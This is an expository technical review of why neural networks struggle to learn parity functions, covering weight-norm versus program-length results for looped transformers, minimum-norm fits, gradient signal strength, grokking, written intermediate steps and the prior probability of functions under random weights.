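For the converse, the network has to store a program of K bits in only about K/log₂ K non-zero weights. The value of a weight of size δ holds very little information, but its position can hold much more, and the zeros around it add nothing to the norm. For example, a single non-zero weight in a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million possible positions, so its position can store about 20 bits.

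The first version of Musat's preprint, from May 2026, illustrates this with permutations. A permutation of 1,000 items corresponds to a matrix with a single 1 in every row and every column. There are 1,000! such matrices, so the 1,000 non-zero weights store about 8,500 bits.

In general, a matrix with b rows and b columns, of which k entries are δ and the rest are zero, can store log₂ C(b²,k) bits. This is the same count as for the relevant inputs of a sparse parity. The network uses the stored pattern in three stages:

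1. A reader goes through the matrix one entry per step and writes the entries into memory, after the input string.
2. A fixed machine decodes the pattern into the original program.
3. The same machine runs the program on the input.

The reader uses on the order of b weights, so b must be much smaller than k. But b² must be much larger than k, or the positions would store too few bits. Setting b to k/log₂ k satisfies both conditions. Each stored weight then holds close to log₂ k bits, and the reader's share of the norm becomes negligible as k grows.

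Both directions thus give the same logarithm. There are C(W²,W) ways to place W weights in a W × W matrix, and log₂ C(W²,W) is about W log₂ W. Describing the weights takes about that many bits, and a pattern of W weights cannot store more than that.

The first version of the preprint gave a weaker result for programs in general. Its construction stored each bit of the program in the sign of a separate weight, which takes K weights plus a constant, while its lower bound was a constant multiple of K/log K. Storing the program in the positions of the weights instead closed this gap.

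#### Simulating a machine

To run programs, Musat simulates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each position of the transformer holds the symbol in one cell, and one position also holds the machine's head and current state. Attention gives every position access to its two neighbours and to the head. For each combination of state and symbol, four hidden units detect it and make the required change. Each pass through the loop carries out one step of the machine.

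This simulator can also compute parity directly, without a stored program. A Turing machine for parity needs two states and four symbols (the two bits and markers for the start and end), which makes eight combinations of state and symbol. Each combination has four units with a total of 14 input weights, so the eight combinations have 112. With the attention layer, the outputs and the other connections, the network has about 250 non-zero weights, all of size 1. Many of them are unnecessary because the machine never moves left. The six weights of the running bit did not include the parts that fetch the next bit and stop at the end of the string. With these parts, the squared norm of full parity is still at most about 250 for strings of every length.

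### What fixed precision rules out

With constant precision, every common norm in effect counts the non-zero weights. If there are W of them, the squared norm lies between δ²W and M²W. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, the sum of absolute values and the sum of squares both equal W. *An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning* (2018) makes the same observation about ternary weights. In its experiments with a penalty on squared weights, 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of the trained weights were non-zero, depending on the dataset.

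Counting weights removes the advantage of averaging in two-layer networks. At d = 100, the exact average of bumps has about 1.9 × 10³⁰ hidden units, each reading all 100 inputs. Its R-norm is only 503 because the weights are extremely small. If the weights had to be multiples of δ, its squared norm would be at least 10³² δ².

The zigzag is now the better choice, with about d² non-zero weights. Its biases grow with d, but a network can build them from copies of a constant input, which keeps the count at order d². The lower bound on the number of wires in sigmoid networks shows that two layers need at least order d²/log² d non-zero weights. Its proof also works for ReLU units. So with fixed precision, parity's squared norm in a two-layer network grows nearly as d², rather than as d.

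Fixed precision also rules out the tiny input weights with which the deep folding network recorded the relevant inputs at very little cost. With ternary weights and no loop, a network needs at least one non-zero weight of size 1 for every relevant input. The following compares squared norms for d = 2²⁰:

| Network | Full parity | Parity of a random half |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, unlimited precision | at most 152 | at most 144 |
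| Deep, ternary weights | 1.0 to 6.3 million | 0.5 to 3.1 million |
| Looped, ternary weights | at most about 250 | grows like d/log₂ d |

The upper limits in the middle row come from a tree of |x − y| updates, with about six weights for each.

In the middle row, full parity still needs at least as large a norm as the parity of the half, by the earlier argument of fixing the irrelevant inputs, so fixed precision alone does not reverse the order of these two functions. Adding the loop gives full parity a small norm, since one small set of weights treats all the inputs alike. The parity of the random half cannot have an equally small norm, because the network has to store which inputs count.

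The loop alone would not be enough either, because with unlimited precision a looped network could store a whole subset in the digits of a single weight while adding almost nothing to the norm. Musat assumes constant precision for a related reason. A network with real-valued weights can hold an infinite amount of information and compute functions that no program can compute.

The practical effect of fixed precision depends on the step size δ. If δ is 1/1,024, requiring one non-zero weight per input means only that the squared norm of full parity on 2²⁰ inputs is at least 1. A slightly adjusted folding network, with first-layer weights of 1/512 and later weights of 1 or 2, computes the parity of any subset of these inputs, and its squared norm is below 200, excluding biases. So norms far below program length are still possible until the number of inputs is much larger than 1/δ².

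#### Ternary weights in two layers

With fixed precision but no loop, the norm can measure something quite different from program length. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, study two-layer networks with discrete weights. They use a one-to-one correspondence between these networks and formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of ANDs. For example, the DNF formula for two-bit parity is

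(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂).

Mingard (2025) states in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that the length of a function's shortest DNF formula corresponds to the minimum weight norm of the network, so weight decay favours short formulas.

Parity has no short DNF formula. An AND that leaves out one input stays true when that input flips, although the parity changes. Every AND must therefore include all d inputs, which makes it true for exactly one string. Each of the 2^(d−1) strings with an odd number of ones then needs its own AND. For 20 bits, that means 524,288 ANDs of 20 inputs each.

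The program for parity is the same for all these networks, but the number of weights depends on which operations the network can express briefly. A DNF formula can neither add up its inputs nor repeat an operation, and it needs millions of weights for 20-bit parity. A two-layer ReLU network can add, so it needs only a few hundred. Only a looped network can also repeat an operation without using more weights.

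### Programs too short for the theorem

Musat's theorem describes what happens as program length grows, so it doesn't give the norm of full parity, whose program length is constant. The running bit and the simulated Turing machine show directly that the norm is low.

K/log₂ K would be badly wrong as a formula for short programs. Specifying the relevant inputs of a ten-input parity takes 78 bits when d = 1,000, and 78/log₂ 78 is about 12. But the machine that decodes and runs a stored program has to be much larger than the machine for parity, which has about 250 weights.

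The approximation improves slowly as programs get longer. For a program of K = 2²⁰ bits, the theorem's value, K/log₂ K, is about 52,400. A matrix with 20,000 rows and 20,000 columns needs about 76,000 non-zero weights to store the program. Even if the reader used only one weight per row, it would add 20,000 more, for a total of about 96,000, almost twice the theorem's value.

A finer step slows the convergence further. The stored weights have size δ, but most of the simulator's weights have size 1. With δ = 1/1,024, each weight of size 1 adds about a million to the squared norm divided by δ². A simulator with only 250 such weights would contribute more than the stored program until the program reached about nine billion bits. In the first version of the preprint, Musat acknowledges that the constants will be large and describes the result as conceptual rather than predictive at small scales.

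For parities of random subsets, however, the theorem does give the correct order, which two-layer networks get wrong. The parity of a random half of the first d positions has a program length of about d bits, so its norm grows without limit as d increases, while the norm of full parity stays constant. Full parity therefore has the smaller norm once d is large enough. The same is true for the parity of ten random inputs, but its program length grows only like 10·log₂ d, so full parity may not have the smaller norm until d is enormous.

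This part of the result needs only a counting argument. Once idle units are deleted, only finitely many fixed-precision networks have a norm below any given bound, so together they compute only finitely many functions. The number of ten-input parities grows with d and eventually exceeds any such limit, so for large d most of them must have a greater norm than full parity.

### Running time and training

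The norm of a looped network does not depend on how many steps it takes. A looped transformer can search all tables of 2^d values for a function whose two-layer norm is close to the maximum. It gets d from the length of the input, so its weights are the same for every d and its norm stays constant, even as the running time becomes extremely long. The inner product modulo 2 also has a constant norm in a looped network, although its norm in a two-layer network is exponential.

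Program length ignores running time, so Musat's theorem needs the network to be able to run for as many steps as the program takes. A network with a limited number of steps may need more weights. The circuits in Jacot's theorem are an extreme case because they cannot loop at all.

The theorem also concerns the smallest possible norm, which training may not reach. The first version of the preprint proves that no algorithm can calculate the smallest number of non-zero weights for every function. If one could, it would also approximate program length to within a logarithmic factor, which is known to be impossible.

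Musat proves that weight decay can compress the data almost as well as the best program, assuming that training finds the best possible network. The training objective is the number of bits needed to encode the labels plus λ times the norm. Since each weight stores a logarithmic number of bits, λ has to grow like a logarithm to turn the norm into program length. Let C be the smallest total length of a program and the labels encoded with its help. If λ is close to (log₂ C)/δ², the ratio of the total length achieved by weight decay to C tends to 1.

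Choosing λ this way requires an estimate of C, though only its logarithm matters. The result also assumes that the best program keeps getting longer as the amount of data grows. It therefore does not cover examples labelled by full parity without errors, because a program of constant length fits any number of them.

The preprint has a single author, has not been peer reviewed, and contains no experiments. The first version lists several untested predictions, including that weight decay should help more on tasks with short programs and that coarser weights should strengthen the preference for such programs. It also identifies the gap between minimum-norm networks and trained networks as the natural next problem. Musat's results on random weights suggest that the link to program length holds only at the minimum norm.

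### Measuring description length directly

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training objective for transformers that favours short programs by measuring description length in bits, rather than relying on the weight norm. The description length is the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to encode the labels with the network's help.

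The number of bits needed to describe a network depends on the code. Shaw and colleagues prove that, for some codes, the smallest total number of bits is at most a constant above the best total achievable with any program, as the network's time and memory limits grow. This guarantee is stronger than Musat's, which allows the difference to grow with program length as long as the ratio tends to 1.

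The construction also uses a fixed interpreter, but it puts the program in a prefix before the input. All layers share the same weights, so a longer running time does not lengthen the description. Unused positions in the prefix add nothing to the norm.

They also consider storing the program in the matrices of the ReLU network instead. A longer program then needs a matrix with more rows and more columns, so with their construction and standard compression methods, the bound on description length grows with the square of program length. Musat's matrices also have many more entries than the program has bits, but nearly all the entries are zero and do not add to the norm.

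To make the objective suitable for gradient descent, Shaw and colleagues use a code in which a weight is cheap to describe if it lies close to one of a few shared values, or if its exact value does not matter. They tested this objective on parity. One transformer started from weights that they had produced with a compiler from a hand-written program, and others started from random weights. All of them fitted the training data perfectly, but they differed on strings of new lengths:

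| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the labels only | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The objective favours the compiled network, whose description is more than 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights did not find it or anything comparable. For parity, then, the failure lay in the search for a short description. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler problem, training a small two-layer network to copy its input. The shared values merged into a single cluster during training, while the short solution needed several distinct ones.

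## Whether norm minimisation and training find parity from samples

Many functions agree with parity on a learner's sample of labelled strings but differ from it elsewhere. If training with weight decay worked perfectly, it would return the minimum-norm fit, the function of least representation cost among those that match all the labels. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes this as an idealised view of gradient-based training. Whether the minimum-norm fit is parity depends on the number of examples.

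### How many examples identify a parity

Suppose the learner knows that the labels are the parity of some subset of the d inputs. Let sᵢ be 1 if input i is in the subset and 0 if not. Each example then gives one linear equation modulo 2. With three bits, for instance:

| Bits | Ones counted | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | odd | s₁ = 1 |
| 1 1 0 | even | s₁ + s₂ = 0 |
| 1 1 1 | odd | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1 |

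The first two equations give s₁ = s₂ = 1, and the third gives s₃ = 1, so the function is full parity.

A wrong subset agrees with a random example half of the time, so it agrees with all n examples with probability 2^(−n). There are fewer than 2^d wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them agrees with all n examples is below 2^(d−n). For d = 1,000, solving the equations for 1,010 examples finds the right subset more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

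A learner that picked the shortest program matching the labels would need even fewer examples of full parity. A function that is wrong on at least a tenth of all strings matches n random examples with probability at most 0.9^n. When programs receive d as input, only a fixed number are as short as parity's, so the number of examples needed to rule out those that are wrong this often doesn't grow with d.

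The same holds for Musat's looped networks with fixed precision, because only finitely many of them have a weight norm as low as full parity's. Musat derives generalisation bounds for these networks from their weight norm.

### The minimum-norm fit in two layers

In a two-layer network, the minimum-norm fit does much worse. With up to d random examples, an affine function almost always fits all the labels, and its R-norm is zero. Affine functions are uncorrelated with parity, so the mean squared error over all strings is at least 1, no better than always returning 0. Rounding the output to +1 or −1 hardly helps, because the sign of an affine function changes only along the edges of the cube that its hyperplane slices, at most 2.5 per cent of them at d = 1,000. The rounded function therefore matches full parity on at most 51.3 per cent of strings.

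With 1,100 examples, an affine function no longer fits, but the network can memorise them cheaply. Give each training string xᵢ its own unit,

[(xᵢ·x/d − 0.2)/0.8]₊,

and use the label of xᵢ as the output weight. The unit returns 1 at xᵢ. For two random strings, x·x′/d is typically about 0.03 in size, and the chance that it exceeds 0.2 for any pair among the 1,100 is at most about one in 800. So each unit is almost certainly zero on all the other training strings, and the network fits every label.

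Each unit's input weight vector has length 1/(0.8√d), or about 0.040, so the whole network has an R-norm of 43.5. The minimum-norm fit has an R-norm no larger than this, so it cannot be full parity, which has an R-norm of at least d/8 = 125. It cannot be close to parity either, because a function's correlation with parity is at most 8/d times its R-norm. The correlation is therefore at most 0.35, and the mean squared error is at least 0.42. At d = 10,000 with 11,000 examples, the memorising network has an R-norm of 138, compared with at least 1,250 for parity, and the minimum-norm fit's error is at least 0.79.

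Ardeshir and colleagues memorise with a smaller norm by having one unit handle a group of training strings with the same label. Memorising g strings separately takes a norm of about g/√d. But a single weight vector of length about √(g/d) can have the same weighted sum, 1 or −1, on all g strings, so sharing a unit reduces the norm by a factor of about √g. The groups can contain order d/ln d strings, because in larger groups the shared unit would also switch on for other training strings. The total norm is then of order n√(ln d)/d.

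This is below parity's minimum norm, which is of order d, until n reaches order d²/√(log d). They prove that if n grows more slowly than d²/√(log d), then with probability at least 1/2 over the sample, every minimum-norm fit has root-mean-square error at least 1 in the limit of large d. The result also holds for parities on any fixed fraction of the inputs.

The theorem gives a growth rate and is unreliable for particular values of d. The lemma on memorising bounds the norm by 4n√(ln d)/d, but the last step of the printed proof drops a factor of 16. For d = 1,000 and n = 1,100, the printed bound is 11.6, which would make the theorem's error bound 0.66. Restoring the factor raises the bound on the norm to 185, which is above 125, so the theorem gives no conclusion at this size. The lemma also requires n to be below an unspecified constant times d². Neither problem affects the growth rate or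 the calculation with one unit per example.

Both arguments bound the squared error. With more than d examples, they don't rule out a function whose outputs are tiny but often have the right sign.

#### When the minimum-norm fit succeeds

As the number of examples grows, memorising them eventually requires as large a weight norm as computing parity. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that on the order of d³/ε² examples are enough for every minimum-norm fit to have a mean squared error of at most ε, after clipping its outputs to the range from −1 to 1.

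The proof uses the fact that the minimum-norm fit never has a greater norm than parity, whose norm is of order d. The average correlation of functions of norm B with random labels on n strings is at most about 2B√(d/n). With B of order d, this bound is of order √(d³/n). Once n is much larger than d³, functions of such low norm are too constrained to fit the sample by accident, so a perfect fit on the sample implies a small error on other strings.

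The two theorems leave a gap of roughly a factor of d. Ardeshir and colleagues suspect that there are ways to memorise the examples with a smaller norm, which would raise the number of examples at which the minimum-norm fit still fails. Whether they are right depends on an open question about how smooth a two-layer network can be while fitting n examples.

For the parity of k inputs, whose norm is of order k, the same proof needs only order k²d/ε² examples. The following compares how the number of examples grows with d, for a fixed error:

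| Learner | Full parity | Parity of ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equations modulo 2 | d | d |
| Shortest program, given d | constant | at most log d |
| Two-layer minimum-norm fit | between d²/√(log d) and d³ | at most d |

The shortest program needs fewer examples than the two-layer minimum-norm fit to find full parity, but more to find the parity of ten inputs. Whether a learner minimises norm or program length therefore affects what it concludes from data.

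This argument does not carry over to deep networks. With ten hidden layers, full parity on 1,000 bits has a squared norm of at most 73, while the memorising network with one unit per example has a squared norm of 87. Another deep network may memorise the examples with a smaller norm, so this comparison does not show that the minimum-norm fit is parity.

### Three explanations for a failure

A trained network that fits its sample of parity but fails on new strings could do so for any of three reasons:

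- **Norm.** The minimum-norm fit is not parity, so even perfect training would fail.
- **Search.** The minimum-norm fit is parity, but training ends somewhere else.
- **Signal.** The gradient, which tells training how to change each weight, hardly depends on which parity produced the labels.

A search can fail because the signal is weak or for other reasons. For example, search failed when Shaw and colleagues trained transformers from random weights.

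Training on fresh examples at every step rules out the norm explanation, because only parity keeps fitting new strings. The gradient at the starting weights shows how strong the signal is.

### How much the gradient reveals

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, calculate this signal for a single ReLU unit whose input weights are all 1. Suppose training tries to increase the correlation between the unit's output and the label. The gradient for input weight i is then the average, over all strings, of

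label × xᵢ × (1 if the unit is on, 0 if it is off).

Suppose the label is the parity of k inputs. Multiplying the label by a relevant input xᵢ removes xᵢ and leaves the parity of the other k − 1 inputs. Multiplying it by an irrelevant input adds that input and gives the parity of k + 1 inputs. The gradient can therefore be used to distinguish relevant inputs from irrelevant ones if the unit's on-off pattern correlates more strongly with the parity of k − 1 inputs than with the parity of k + 1.

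For 31 inputs, the correlations of the on-off pattern with parities of different sizes are, ignoring signs:

| Inputs in the parity | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 29 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.072 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | 0.000003 | 0.0025 | 0.072 |

When the label is the parity of two inputs, the gradient is 0.072 for the relevant weights and 0.0025 for the others. For four inputs, the values are 0.0025 and 0.00028, and detecting the difference takes on the order of 100,000 examples. For the parity of k inputs out of d, Barak and colleagues show that order d^(k−1) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

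Their experiments used fresh random strings at every step. They trained fifteen kinds of network, including two-layer ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 units, on parities of k = 2, 3 and 4 inputs out of d = 10, 20 and 30. For every combination of network, batch size, loss function and type of starting weights, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates tried. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k.

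In most of these runs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the relevant weights grew steadily during this plateau, before the error improved. Two other results also suggest that training was not searching at random for the right inputs. Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on the order of the examples.

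For larger k, the power of d becomes impractically large. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that fully connected networks of bounded size need at least order d^(k−1) steps on fresh examples if the distribution of their starting weights favours no direction. For the parity of k = 10 inputs out of d = 1,000, that is on the order of 10²⁷ steps.

#### Data, width, time and luck

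Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, give a lower bound that combines four resources. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps, τ the error in each component of the gradient, and δ a probability. If

rT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½·C(d,k),

then for some parity of k inputs, the first T steps are, with probability at least 1 − δ, the same as if the labels had carried no information about it. An error of τ corresponds to a sample of about 1/τ² examples.

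With a million weights, a million steps and a million examples, τ is about 0.001. If δ = 0.01, the left-hand side is 10²⁰. For ten inputs out of 1,000, the right-hand side is 1.3 × 10²³, so this training fails on some ten-input parity at least 99 per cent of the time. The two-layer minimum-norm fit can learn any such parity from a number of examples proportional to d, so the obstacle to training is the weak gradient signal rather than the norm. However, the theorem allows for gradient errors chosen by an adversary, which are worse than ordinary sampling noise.

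Network width and training examples can partly replace each other. Edelman and colleagues analyse two-layer networks in which each hidden unit starts with only s non-zero input weights. For s below k, order (d/k)^s units and order (d/k)^(k−s−1) examples are enough to identify the relevant inputs in a few steps. Increasing s by one multiplies the width by d/k and divides the number of examples by the same factor. The extra units act as a parallel search, because some of them happen to start with non-zero weights on the relevant inputs.

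They also trained ordinary two-layer networks on parities of three inputs out of 100, with 50 runs for each combination of width and sample size. The share of successful runs rose from none to all as either width or sample size increased, and wider networks succeeded with smaller samples. The number of examples alone, which is what the theorems on the minimum-norm fit use, therefore cannot predict whether training succeeds.

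### Full parity and the starting weights

The lower bound of Edelman and colleagues is uninformative for full parity. There is only one way to choose all d inputs, so C(d,d) is 1, and a learner could be built to output that one function.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* closes this gap by proving that perturbed gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above some minimal size, including full parity. The proof shows that the on-off patterns of ReLU units correlate very weakly with large parities.

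The table for 31 inputs seems to contradict this, since the correlation rises again to 0.072 for the largest parity. But that unit had equal weights, which is a special case. For a unit with weights w₁, …, w_d, consider a wave sin(t·w·x) or cos(t·w·x). Its correlation with full parity is at most

|sin(t·w₁)| × |sin(t·w₂)| × … × |sin(t·w_d)|.

The on-off pattern of a unit is a mixture of such waves with different values of t. If every weight is +1 or −1, all the factors equal 1 at t = π/2, so some waves correlate strongly with parity. If the weights are random real numbers, no value of t makes all the factors large at once, and the product is typically about 2^(−d).

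Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that gradient descent learns full parity efficiently if each starting weight is +1 or −1 at random. They also prove that adding Gaussian noise to these weights prevents learning if the noise has a large enough constant standard deviation σ, but that learning still succeeds for σ up to order 1/d. In the product of sines, the noise shrinks the peak at t = π/2 on average by a factor of e^(π²σ²d/8). At d = 100, this factor is about 3.4 for σ = 0.1 and about 66,000 for σ = 0.3.

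Both results use the same target and the same kind of network, so the minimum norm of parity is the same too. Only the signal at the start differs, so comparing them is the clearest way to separate the effect of the signal from that of the norm.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) distinguishes two obstacles to search, weak signal and local minima. It studies a tree in which each node combines two values using a table of eight numbers. With the right tables, every node computes a two-bit parity, and the tree computes full parity. No local minimum of least norm obstructs learning it. But if all the table entries start at 1/2, every node's output is independent of its inputs. The tree's output can correlate with full parity only after each of the d/2 nodes at the bottom has changed. The first effect of this correlation on the loss is therefore a product of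 at least d/2 small changes, so although a path to the solution exists, the slope along it is practically zero at the start.

None of these experiments tests the theorem about minimum-norm fits with fewer than order d²/√(log d) examples. A test could train a two-layer network on full parity, starting from ±1 weights, with weight decay and between d and d² examples. The gradient would then carry enough signal, and if the network fitted the sample at a norm far below d/8, the norm would explain its failure to learn parity.

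### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

The experiments with weight decay and small samples use sparse parities. They often show *grokking*, in which the network fits its training examples early but its accuracy on new examples stays at chance until it suddenly rises much later. Barak and colleagues reliably observed grokking with weight decay when they reused samples much smaller than d^k.

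*A Tale of Two Circuits* looks at what changes inside the network. Its two-layer networks had 1,000 hidden units and learned the parity of three inputs out of 40 from 1,000 examples, with weight decay of 0.01. In all five runs, accuracy on new strings jumped from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted the training examples. Just before the jump, the norms of a few units grew quickly while the others shrank. Afterwards, six units were enough to reproduce the network's predictions in three of the runs, and eight were enough in the other two.

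Minimising the norm favours parity over memorisation here. Memorising 1,000 examples with one unit each would take an R-norm of at least 158, but the three-input parity needs at most 6.9. So during the long period before the jump, a low-norm fit existed but training had not yet found it. If training had stopped then, the network would have appeared unable to generalise, when the cause was that the search was incomplete.

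*A Tale of Two Circuits* notes that training never found the four-unit network for this parity. This does not mean that training missed the minimum norm. After the best rescaling, the four-unit network has a squared norm of 18, including biases, while the eight-unit network needs only 16. Each of the eight units computes

½·[s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ − 1]₊,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the signs of the setting it detects.

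*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that, with high probability, a narrow network needs large output weights to fit a sample of a random sparse parity if its hidden units have no connection to the target. This is the case before training has found the relevant inputs, so weight decay penalises fitting the sample that early and favours a fit that uses the relevant inputs.

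Weight decay also affects when a network begins to generalise. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) trained fully connected networks on sparse parity and recorded their weight norm at that point. Changing the learning rate by a factor of four changed the time they took to generalise by about the same factor, but the norm by only about 3 per cent. Changing the weight decay shifted the norm consistently. The norm also depended on the number of training examples, so no single value marked when a network had learned the correct function.

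It is less clear that weight decay causes grokking. In the simplified model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), weight decay changes the length of the delay and the final accuracy but does not determine whether grokking occurs. Learning in that model does not require finding which inputs matter, and the paper leaves ReLU networks on sparse parity to future work.

Training can also change suddenly and still reach the wrong function. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) studies how to recover a list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. With weight decay alone, the error on new data changed abruptly late in training, but the model still did not generalise. The bias toward small squared weights did not favour the correct solution, and the sample-size theorem predicts the same kind of failure for full parity.

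### Written intermediate steps

A transformer can avoid the weak signal of a large parity by writing down intermediate results, known as a chain of thought. Each step then computes the parity of only two bits, which has the strongest signal in the table for 31 inputs. If the conjecture about training steps holds, learning a two-input parity takes order d steps, while learning a ten-input parity directly takes order d⁹.

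*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a bound on how well transformers generalise on full parity. The bound is favourable with written steps and much weaker without them. The weaker bound does not prove that learning fails without the steps, but the steps had a large effect in experiments.

In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers that had learned to write out the steps computed parity perfectly at every tested length from 8 to 256. Erasing the written steps reduced their accuracy to between 49.3 and 50.9 per cent, so these networks had not learned to compute parity internally. Other transformers, trained without written steps but with targets besides the final answer, solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. The architecture could therefore compute these parities without written steps, and the additional targets gave training enough signal to find the weights.

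A network can also learn with written steps that are later removed. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits the parity of k inputs into a tree of two-bit parities. With four relevant inputs out of eight, the network first learns to write the parities of two pairs and then combines them. Training gradually replaces the written results with blanks, until the network has to compute them in its hidden layers. In the experiments, each stage lasted 500 training steps, for a total of 2,000.

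*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. The network first learns a hidden parity using written steps. Training then removes these steps, starting from the left, until the network gives the answer directly. Learning the same class of parities without such steps is hard for gradient-based methods. However, the network's activation function is already a zigzag that returns 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, so the network only has to learn which inputs to add up.

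## Whether a low minimum norm means a high prior probability

Weight decay also has an interpretation in terms of probability. Suppose that before any data arrive, every weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability density of a network is then proportional to e^(−N/2σ²), where N is its squared weight norm, so a penalty on squared weights favours the most probable single network that fits the data. (Musat notes that this holds only when the penalty is part of the loss. Most developers of large networks now shrink the weights directly after each step, which breaks the equivalence.)

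The same distribution also gives every function a prior probability, which is the total probability of all the networks that compute it. A function can have a network with a very low weight norm and still have a low prior, because few other networks compute it.

### The cheapest network and all the networks

Ten parallel connections carry a bit x to an output unit, which returns 1 if any signal arrives and 0 otherwise. Each weight is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. Each non-zero weight makes a network four times less probable, so a network's probability falls exponentially with its squared norm, as it does for Gaussian weights.

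| Function | Least squared norm | Probability of one cheapest network | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Copy x | 1 | 2.7% | 89.3% |

A penalty on the norm ranks "always 0" first. But only one network computes "always 0", while 1,023 networks copy the bit, so a network with random weights copies the bit about eight times as often as it computes "always 0".

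In large networks, the norm of random weights is almost never close to the minimum norm. If a network has a million Gaussian weights, its squared norm is within half a per cent of 1,000,000σ² in more than 99.9 per cent of draws. Nearly all random networks therefore have almost the same norm, and a function's prior probability depends on the share of them that compute it.

For programs, the two rankings nearly agree. If coin flips generate a program bit by bit, the shortest program for a string has probability 2^(−K), where K is the program's length. By the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, the total probability of all programs for that string is at most a constant times 2^(−K). The ten connections show that networks need not behave this way.

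### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated priors in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appeared. Their network had seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Seven bits form 128 strings, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and if all were equally likely, almost certainly none would appear twice in a sample. In samples of up to 10¹⁰ networks, some functions appeared repeatedly. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common would appear in about one draw in 89. If this pattern continues through all the functions, their priors span 39 orders of magnitude.

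All the common functions were simple by a Lempel-Ziv measure, which estimates how far a string can be compressed by looking for repetitions. Valle Pérez and his colleagues applied it to the 128 bits of each function's truth table, as a computable stand-in for program length. The results agreed with an upper bound of the form

prior probability ≤ 2^(−aK̃ + b),

where K̃ is the estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

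A theorem about the simplest possible network shows one source of this bias. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied a perceptron, a single threshold unit, with n inputs that are each 0 or 1 and a threshold of zero. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, a random perceptron is equally likely to return 1 on any number of input strings from 0 to 2^n − 1. For example, if the two weights have sizes 2 and 1, the four choices of signs give perceptrons that return 1 on three, two, one and zero strings.

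Only one function returns 1 on no strings, so "always 0" has a prior of 2^(−n). Far more functions return 1 on about half of the strings, and all the functions with the same count share a total probability of 2^(−n). The perceptron therefore favours unbalanced functions on average. Mingard and colleagues also prove that, for infinitely wide networks, this preference grows stronger with every added ReLU layer. The preference counts against parity, which returns 1 on exactly half of the strings.

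#### Turning the bias down

These experiments could not show whether the bias towards simple functions explains good generalisation, because in ReLU networks this bias hardly changes with the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive number never changes the sign of the output, so random weights of any size give the same priors. The preference for simple functions in such a network therefore cannot come from small weights.

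Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. They kept the seven Boolean inputs, used ten layers of width 40, and varied the standard deviation of the weights, in scaled units, from 1 to 8. Larger weights put a tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

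At 1, the prior fell roughly as 2^(−K̃). The number of functions of a given complexity grows roughly as 2^K̃, which cancelled that fall, so random networks produced simple and complex functions about equally often. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that random networks almost always computed one.

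The difference also appeared after training. Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 strings, from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. It usually found functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually found more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

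Mingard, Rees and colleagues prove in their supplement that the bias disappears in the limit of infinitely many chaotic layers, where all functions are equally probable.

### Parity as a string

To apply the Lempel-Ziv measure, we list the strings in binary order and write down the output for each. For parity, this gives

0110 1001 1001 0110 …,

the Thue–Morse sequence. Each time its length doubles, the second half is the first half with every bit flipped, because the new leading input is 1 instead of 0. The parity of the last input alone gives 0101…, since that input alternates.

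The measure reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word is the shortest stretch that does not already occur earlier, where the earlier copy may overlap it. The two tables start as follows:

```
Last input:   0 | 1 | 010101...
Full parity:  0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1100 | 1011 | 010010 | 110011 | ...
```

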